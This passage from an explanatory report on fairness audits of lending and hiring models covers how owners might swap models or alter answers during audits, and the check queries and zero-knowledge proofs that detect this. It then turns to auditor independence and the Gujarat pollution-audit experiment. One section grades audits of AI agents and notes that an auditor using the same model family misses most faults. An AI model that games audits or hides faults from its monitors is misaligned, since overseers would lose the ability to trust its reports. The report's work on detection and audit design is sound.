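With 100 people in each group, the auditor can't tell whether the bank passes the four-fifths rule, but with 2,000, the auditor can tell that it very probably fails. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 20 times as many people reduce it by a factor of only about 4.5. The largest samples in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues had 50 people in each group, which would leave a margin of about 19 points at these approval rates, so it is not surprising that more queries helped so much.

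The smaller group largely determines the margin of error. With 2,000 white applicants and 100 Black applicants, it is still 10 points, and adding more white applicants would hardly reduce it. The formula accounts only for random sampling error, not for errors in estimated race, a sample that differs from the bank's real applicants, or answers that the owner has changed.

### Why answers alone may not reveal a substitution

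An owner usually knows when an auditor is testing its model. It could have the auditor test a fairer version than the one its customers use, and so avoid fixing the real one. The answers would look plausible because a fair model could have given them, and the auditor has no record of how the live model would have answered the same questions. The audited and live models can also differ innocently, if the owner updates the model after the audit.

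*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from outside fairness testing. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, repeatedly run the same searches, and deleted the advertisements it found. The regulators then saw fewer scam advertisements than ordinary users did.

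A few changed answers can be enough. Godinot and colleagues prove that an owner who wants to reduce a measured gap from *d* to an accepted limit ε must change at least

(*d* − ε) × *n*

answers, where *n* is the size of the smaller group in the test. With 100 people in each group, bringing our bank's gap down from 15 points to 10 takes five changes. A shift of five points is well within the margin of error of 13.7, so the auditor could easily put it down to chance. With 2,000 people in each group, the owner would have to change at least 100 answers, so a larger sample makes an audit harder to manipulate as well as more precise.

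### Detecting changed answers

One defence, proposed in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), is to compare the model's answers with facts the auditor already knows. An auditor of a credit model, for example, might hold records showing which past borrowers repaid. If the model is supposed to be accurate but its answers during the audit often disagree with those records, somebody may have altered the answers to look fair. The paper notes that this works only if the owner does not know exactly what the auditor knows. The disagreement could also have an innocent cause, such as a change in the economy since those loans.

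An auditor can also include some queries for which it already has the live model's answer, for instance because it sent them earlier through the public service as an ordinary customer would. If the owner changes *m* of *n* answers and cannot recognise the *k* check queries, the chance that it changes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)^*k*.

If five of 200 answers were changed, 20 checks would detect the manipulation about 40% of the time. A bank that uses a vendor's model can readily make many such checks by keeping the scores it received for real applicants and testing whether the audited model reproduces them.

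Godinot and colleagues propose making manipulation harder by hiding which answers the auditor checks. The owner has to answer far more queries than the auditor needs. The auditor then collects only the answers it wants through private information retrieval, a form of encryption that keeps the owner from learning which ones were looked up. Because the owner does not know which answers count, it has to falsify many more of them to be confident of passing. If that meant changing 20 in every 200, the same 20 checks would detect it 88% of the time. The owner does not have to alter its model or reveal its internals, but the regulator needs the power to make it take part.

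These defences assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers an owner that works with a dishonest auditor. In its method, several auditors report over many rounds so that the honest ones can compare each new report with past ones.

### From a fixed model to a verified decision

Statistical checks can make substitution risky, but they can't prove which model produced an answer. Cryptography can, while keeping the model secret.

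*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early version, which also addresses the shortage of data on race. Each person splits the answer to a sensitive question into two random-looking shares and sends one to the company and the other to a regulator. Suppose 1 stands for Black, and the shares are numbers from 0 to 99, with counting starting again at 0 after 99. A Black applicant might draw 37 at random for the regulator and send 64 to the company. These add up to 101, which wraps round to 1, but neither number reveals anything by itself.

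The company and the regulator then use a technique called secure multi-party computation to calculate jointly on the shares. Both learn whether the model satisfies a fairness condition, here a version of the AIR. Neither learns anybody's race, and the regulator does not see the model. If the model passes, the regulator keeps a digital fingerprint of it. An applicant who is later refused can ask the regulator to check that the certified model would have given the same answer. The check exposes a different model in use only if somebody challenges a decision on which the two models disagree. It also assumes that the company and the regulator do not collude.

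*Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal et al., 2020) presents a certificate for any existing model, however the owner trained it. A regulator certifies the model, and secure computation then verifies the answer to each customer's query. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) objects that running such a computation with every customer limits how many customers a company can serve.

Many newer systems use zero-knowledge proofs, with which an owner can prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else about it. A complete scheme has four steps:

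1. The owner commits to one model. It puts the weights and a random number through a public formula and publishes the resulting short code. The code reveals nothing about the weights, but the owner cannot later pass off a different model as the one behind it.
2. The auditor chooses the test cases and keeps them secret until the owner has committed, so the owner cannot fit the model to the test.
3. The owner runs the committed model on the test cases and reports the gap, with a proof that this model produced it. If the gap is within the agreed limit, the auditor certifies the code.
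4. When the model is in use, each decision comes with a proof that the model behind the certified code produced it from that applicant's data.

The woman who applied to our bank could therefore verify that the certified model gave her 0.81, although neither she nor the bank ever sees the weights.

The order of the first two steps matters. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that a certificate may not hold in use if the owner knew the test data beforehand, and that six of nine published schemes are at least partly exposed to this problem.

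The proofs use polynomials, which are expressions such as 2*x*³ + 5*x*. Two different polynomials whose highest power is three can agree at no more than three values of *x*. The owner turns the model's calculation into equations between polynomials, and the auditor tests them at values picked at random from, say, 2⁶⁴ possibilities. A false equation will almost certainly fail the test, so the auditor can confirm a long calculation with short checks, without repeating it. The owner also masks the numbers it sends, which keeps the weights secret.

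### What the proofs cost

Proving every decision can be slow, so Franzese and colleagues replace the fourth step with spot checks. After each decision, the customer sends the auditor a fingerprint of the query and the answer, in an exchange that takes about a quarter of a second. Later the owner proves the size of the gap across all its recorded decisions. The auditor then picks ν decisions at random from each group, and the owner must prove that the certified model produced them and that the records are genuine. If cheating has changed the measured gap by ε, the chance of detecting it is at least

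1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν.

For a change of one percentage point, 1,000 checks in each group would miss the cheating at most 0.7% of the time, and 3,800 would miss it about five times in a billion. The larger audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop for logistic regression, a simple type of model that many lenders use. For a neural network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues only estimated the time, at 9.7 seconds for each decision the model had made.

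*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on the gap from the model's weights and general statistics about the population, such as census figures, without running the model on test cases. The system produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds on a laptop. But the limit is too loose to be informative. It was above 1 for every model whose gap the paper reports, although a gap between two rates cannot be larger than 1. One neural network had a true gap of 0.007 and a limit of about 55. *FairZK* suggests using the limit to compare models of the same design, which may be reasonable, but the limit could not show that a lender meets a legal or contractual target.

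*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) describes the strongest recent system, which handles far larger models. It follows the first three steps for large language models, and the auditor chooses the test after the owner has committed.

| | Models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Model with 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a proof | 41 to 59 seconds | 131 seconds |
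| Time to verify it | Under half a second | Under half a second |

The owner also needs two to three and a half minutes to commit to one of the smaller models, but only once for each version. Earlier systems designed to prove how an owner had trained its model needed about 15 minutes for a single training step of a much smaller network. Liang and colleagues avoid this delay by proving only how the finished model performs.

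Liang and colleagues calculated these times for a single input of 512 tokens (word fragments), not a full fairness audit, by timing the main parts of the calculation separately and adding them up. An audit of two groups of 2,000 people would have 4,000 such inputs if each application took up one. If the owner saved no time by combining them, the proofs would take about two to three days on one graphics processor for the smaller models and about six days for the largest, which is practical for a yearly audit. A proof for a single decision would involve a calculation similar to the one for a single input, so a mortgage applicant could wait for one, but Meta could not produce one in each advertising auction.

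Most credit models are much smaller than this, so computing time is probably not the main obstacle for lenders. *ZK-SR117* (2026) sketches how a bank could regularly prove to its supervisor that its fairness measures are within agreed limits, without revealing the model or the data. To save computing time, the design proves some measures from summary counts instead of running the model on each case. Unless something else links those counts to the model's answers, the proof confirms only the bank's arithmetic, much as Guidehouse could confirm Meta's calculations but not the totals behind them.

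### What a valid proof leaves open

A cryptographic proof shows that a calculation gave a particular result, but somebody still has to choose the right fairness measure to calculate. The check that Liang and colleagues describe compares the model's prediction error in two groups. The lender with perfect foresight in the first section would show no gap on that measure, although its AIR was 0.75. Their system accepts other measures, so the auditor could ask for approval rates instead.

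The result also depends on the test data. A model that passes on a national sample can fail among one bank's applicants, and a model that passes across all jobs can fail for one of them, as with pymetrics. Franzese and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring the gap in real decisions, but their proof does not verify each person's group. In the earlier example, where surnames and addresses did not predict race, an owner could validly prove an AIR of 1.00 from BISG estimates although the true ratio was 0.75.

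For a bought model, the most serious gap is that the certificate doesn't cover what others do with the score. Suppose the software company proves that, at a threshold of 0.80, its model would approve 60% of white applicants and 56% of Black applicants, an AIR of 0.93. Our bank uses a threshold of 0.84, at which the rates might be 40% and 30%, an AIR of 0.75. The certificate is still valid, and every applicant can verify her score, but nobody has certified the bank's decisions. The same problem arises if an adjuster raises a score from 0.81 to 0.85, because the software company's proof covers only the 0.81.

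The scheme could cover these later steps if the commitment included them. Franzese and colleagues have the owner commit to both the model and a separate threshold for each group, fitted using the method of Hardt and colleagues. Separate thresholds by race would expose a US lender to the disparate treatment claims described earlier. The approach also assumes that one company controls both the model and the thresholds. In our example, the software company, the adjuster and the bank would each have to commit to its own part and prove that its output followed from the previous output. Liang and colleagues leave proofs involving several such parties to future work.

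A commitment also covers only one version of a model, so each update needs a new commitment and a new test. Fast proofs would help an auditor keep up with updates, which Upstart's monitor could not do. But these proofs measure the gap in the model the owner has chosen and do not involve a search for a fairer one.

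## Who chooses and pays the auditor

The methods in the previous section can expose an owner who swaps models or changes answers, but most of them depend on the auditor being honest. An auditor can mislead without falsifying anything, by picking an easy test or describing a poor result favorably. Whether it has a reason to do so depends largely on who chose it, who pays it and what else it sells.

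### How an auditor's interests can conflict with its findings

The most common conflict of interest is that auditors depend on their clients' fees. Suppose an audit firm gets a quarter of its income from our bank. If it reports an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.75, the bank may hire another firm next year. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence of this problem in other kinds of inspection. For example, car owners tend to stop using emissions-testing stations that fail their cars, so lenient stations win business.

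A second conflict arises when an adjuster audits its own correction, because even an honest adjuster may repeat a mistake. In an earlier example, a simple test found no gap between two groups with the same average score, although a bank with a cut-off of 0.84 approved people from only one of them. An adjuster that audits its correction with the same test will miss the gap again, but an auditor who compared approvals at 0.84 would see it.

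Some firms also sell both the test and the correction. A firm that measures an AIR of 0.78 and then offers the bank a correction has a reason to find a gap before the sale and to find none afterwards. The hope of selling other services can also make an auditor lenient. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which emissions-testing stations with more to sell were more likely to pass cars that exceeded the limits. They also cite Arthur Andersen, which earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron and approved accounts that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Another study, however, found that the chance to sell other services did not affect the quality of experts' reports on takeovers.

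### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reduce fee dependence comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire a certified auditor each year to measure their emissions and report them to the state's pollution control board. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants chose their auditors and paid them an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some or all of the measurements.

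Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board. They took 473 plants around the state's two largest cities and put a random half of them under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
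3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The table gives approximate results for all pollutants combined.

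| Readings above the legal limit | According to back-checks | According to auditors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 44.3% | 15.5% | 28.8 points |
| New rules | 38.5% | 33.1% | 5.4 points |

Under the old rules, auditors reported only about a third of the violations. They recorded particle emissions from boiler chimneys as just below the limit at 73% of plants, while back-checks found only 19% in that range, a gap that honest measurement would not produce. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they also reported more pollution at the plants researchers had assigned to them. The improvement therefore came mainly from the incentives rather than from better firms joining the new system.

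About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because of less water pollution. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% fall. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because nearly all the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings up to one and a half times the limit.

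Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they cannot say how much each helped. They argue that each would be weak without the others. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

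The board approved a permanent version in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random and that plants still pay them, at a fixed price. Who pays the auditor may therefore matter less than whether the audited company can choose the auditor, bargain over the fee or withhold it. Upstart paid its monitor but could not dismiss the monitor without good cause, and Meta paid its reviewer but needed the government to approve its choice.

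### What carries over to audits of models

When a vendor or bank chooses its own fairness auditor, the auditor has the same incentive to please the client that Gujarat's auditors had. Assigning auditors at random and paying them a fixed price would remove much of that incentive, whatever they measure.

Back-checks might work better for models than for factories. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a second auditor can send the same applications to a saved copy of a model and should get the same scores. The checks need not be frequent. If a second auditor repeats a random 20% of audits, a firm that falsifies one audit has an 80% chance of escaping detection, but a firm that falsifies ten has only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). The owner would have to keep each audited version, and the second auditor would need its own information about race. If both auditors used the same BISG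 estimates, they would make the same errors, and the back-check would not reveal them.

Other parts of the Gujarat result depend on legal limits for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, which made it possible for a back-check to show that a report was false. Model audits often lack such standards, so two competent fairness auditors can reach different answers because one measures approval rates and the other measures error rates. Somebody would have to settle the measure, the threshold and the population before random assignment could produce comparable reports.

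Honest audits reduced pollution only because the board could punish the worst plants. New York City's hiring law sets no limit on the gap between groups, so better auditors might produce more truthful reports without making any tool fairer.

A pollution auditor needs only about a day at a plant in each of three seasons, but someone auditing a complicated model may need months to understand it and its data. Duflo and colleagues suggest that regulators could assign an auditor for several years at a time where learning about a client is costly.

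### An oversight board and protected access

Raji and colleagues want an audit oversight board to set standards, accredit auditors and discipline those who break the rules. A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay, so that companies no longer hired their own auditors. They base the board on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse to supervise the auditors of listed companies.

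That board does not assign auditors, and few systems do. Raji and colleagues surveyed 13 audit schemes, from toys to nursing homes. In six of them, the audited company chooses and pays a private third-party auditor. All six require auditors to be accredited, but only two make them rotate between clients. Accreditation is therefore a well-tried safeguard, but the main evidence on assigning auditors comes from Gujarat.

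The proposal also covers auditors nobody has hired. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its ad delivery, and the face-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had investigated it. Raji and colleagues propose professional standards that would limit accredited auditors' legal liability, and auditors who sold a company's information to competitors would lose their credentials. Auditors would get access through a controlled channel, much as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face-recognition software without taking possession of the companies' models.

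A national database of complaints would help the board decide whom to audit, though New York City's enforcement of its hiring law shows the weakness of relying on complaints. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes an earlier version of the plan, which gave the Federal Trade Commission a central role in sharing its access with qualified auditors. That now looks unlikely for fairness audits, since the commission has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

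### Grading independence

Most rules treat an auditor as either independent or not. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) instead grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three axes.

| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor | Substrate: what the auditor's tools share with the audited system | Evidence: what the audit relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
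| 0 | The system's own operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools or hosting, but a different model version | The provider's logs |
| 2 | A separate firm that the client pays | At most a cloud service | Signed records with an outside witness |
| 3 | A firm that a third party appoints and pays | No learned components | Records with proof of how a computer produced them |

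The overall grade is the lowest of the three, on the reasoning that one weak point is enough to spoil an audit. If a regulator appoints the auditor but the auditor uses the same AI model as the company and relies on the system's own account of its actions, the audit gets 0.

Ghanem and Al-Bander designed the scale for AI agents, which act with little supervision, and consider an ordinary audit sufficient for a model that scores applications for a human decision-maker. But the idea of shared components is also useful for fairness corrections. An outside auditor who uses the adjuster's race estimates, test file and fairness measure may miss whatever the adjuster missed, even if the auditor is financially independent.

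The paper also calculates that, for three of four types of fault, an outside firm using the same family of AI model as the audited agent would find and report about 9% of the faults the agent had missed. An internal team with different technology and tamper-proof records would report at least 52% of every type. The paper makes clear that these figures follow from assumed values. It assumes that an outside firm paid by the client reports 90% of the faults it finds, which looks generous. Gujarat's auditors reported about a third of the violations under that arrangement, partly because many of them did not look. The calculation is a good argument for using different tools, but it probably understates the danger of letting the client choose the auditor.

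### Limits on fees and other work

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose rules for auditors of the most advanced AI companies, but those on independence could apply to any model. Audit firms would have to keep audits strictly separate from consulting, and lead auditors could not hold shares in a company they audit. Anyone moving between an audit firm and an AI company, in either direction, would first have to wait through a cooling-off period.

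An audit firm should also avoid depending on one client. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of annual fees as the warning level, so the firm that gets a quarter of its income from our bank would be well above that. Brundage and colleagues think the level may need to be higher for advanced AI, where there are few clients. They add that a fee unaffected by the result is necessary but not enough, since the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that do not leave them dependent on the companies they audit.

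### What current rules forbid

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, including Facebook, to have an independent audit at least once a year. Article 37 sets the conditions for independence, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) sets out how a company checks that the auditor it has chosen meets them. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, the auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative, and the company must publish the report.

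ISO/IEC 42006:2025 is a voluntary international standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, meaning a company's procedures for developing and using AI. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard that bars certification bodies from advising companies on management systems.

| Rule | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Other services on the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit; fees that depend on the result; more than ten years in a row with one auditor | The platform chooses and pays |
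| ISO/IEC 42006 | Consultancy on management systems; other threats to impartiality | The client chooses and pays; the certificate does not show that any particular model is fair |
| New York's Local Law 144 | Involvement with the tool; significant ties to the employer or vendor | The employer or vendor chooses and pays |

None of these rules would have changed the basic arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Ghanem and Al-Bander also point out that ISO/IEC 42006 and New York's law cover only who controls the auditor, not shared technology or the reliability of the evidence.

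The EU's cooling-off period has another gap. A firm that finished building a correction for a platform's ad delivery 13 months ago meets the 12-month condition, even if the platform still uses the correction. The Act's general ban on conflicts of interest might exclude the firm, but a rule based on whether the correction is still in use would be clearer.

### Objections to stricter separation

One objection is that there are too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues accept that a long cooling-off period could exclude much of the small pool of experts on advanced AI. They would let recent employees of AI companies work on narrow technical questions under an independent lead auditor, and publish any exception. The skills needed for credit and hiring audits are less rare. Raji and colleagues would also accredit law firms, journalists and public interest groups. They prefer accreditation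 to government licensing because licensing tends to reduce supply without clearly improving quality. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the experiment needed, probably because it paid better than the market. Low fees may explain part of any shortage.

Strict separation can also waste knowledge. The people who built a correction know best where it might fail, and an auditor who changes clients every year has to start again each time. But Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient at sites they had visited before. Evidence on forced rotation is mixed, though one study of financial audits found that companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a new partner took over. A reasonable compromise is to appoint an auditor for several years and require the adjuster to hand over its code, test results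 and list of known weaknesses, so that the auditor can use the adjuster's knowledge without giving it control over the verdict.

The most serious objection is that an audit can make a product look trustworthy when the auditor barely tested it. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consulting firm ORCAA. Raji and colleagues report that the auditor reviewed documents about only one assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. HireVue controlled how the results were communicated to the public and required readers of the report to sign a confidentiality agreement. Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2023), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, warn that claims to have passed an audit are hard to verify and may make harm worse. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, argues that vague terms allow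 "checkbox compliance" that looks rigorous but ignores real risks.

Even an independent auditor can run a narrow test. Raji and colleagues propose a public register with at least a summary of every audit, so that a company could not hide a bad result or overstate a good one. Ghanem and Al-Bander would have each important record include the population it covers, what the auditor left out and why. A bank's customers could then see, for example, that an audit covered car loans but not credit cards. These details would protect people only if they or a regulator read them, so the auditor should also have the right to publicly correct a client's misleading claims.

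### Whether one firm may both adjust a model and audit the result

One firm should not both adjust a model and audit it if anyone else will rely on the audit as independent. The Digital Services Act would normally forbid this, and so would New York's law if the firm's adjustment was part of the hiring tool. US credit law does not require an outside fairness audit, so a bank can legally let the firm that adjusts its model audit it too.

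The adjuster should still test its own correction before the bank uses it, and the bank can use the results to decide whether to buy it. When the bank shows those results to customers, examiners or a court, it should say that the adjuster ran the tests.

If no other qualified firm is available, the adjuster could take the measurements under these conditions:

1. Somebody else chooses the fairness measure, the cut-off and the test data, after the adjuster has fixed its correction.
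2. A second party that the adjuster did not choose repeats a random share of the measurements, with its own tools and the bank's stored scores.
3. The adjuster's fee does not depend on the result.
4. The published report states that the firm built the correction it measured.

That would be a checked self-assessment, which is more useful than an unchecked one but still not an independent audit. The firm could audit the bank's models independently once the bank had stopped using the firm's correction, a cooling-off period had passed and the firm had no other business with the bank.

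An auditor may recommend repairs, as Upstart's monitor did when it searched for fairer versions of the lending model. But an auditor who builds or sells the version that goes into use has a conflict of interest, because finding that version unfair would mean faulting their own work. The bank then needs someone else to audit that version.
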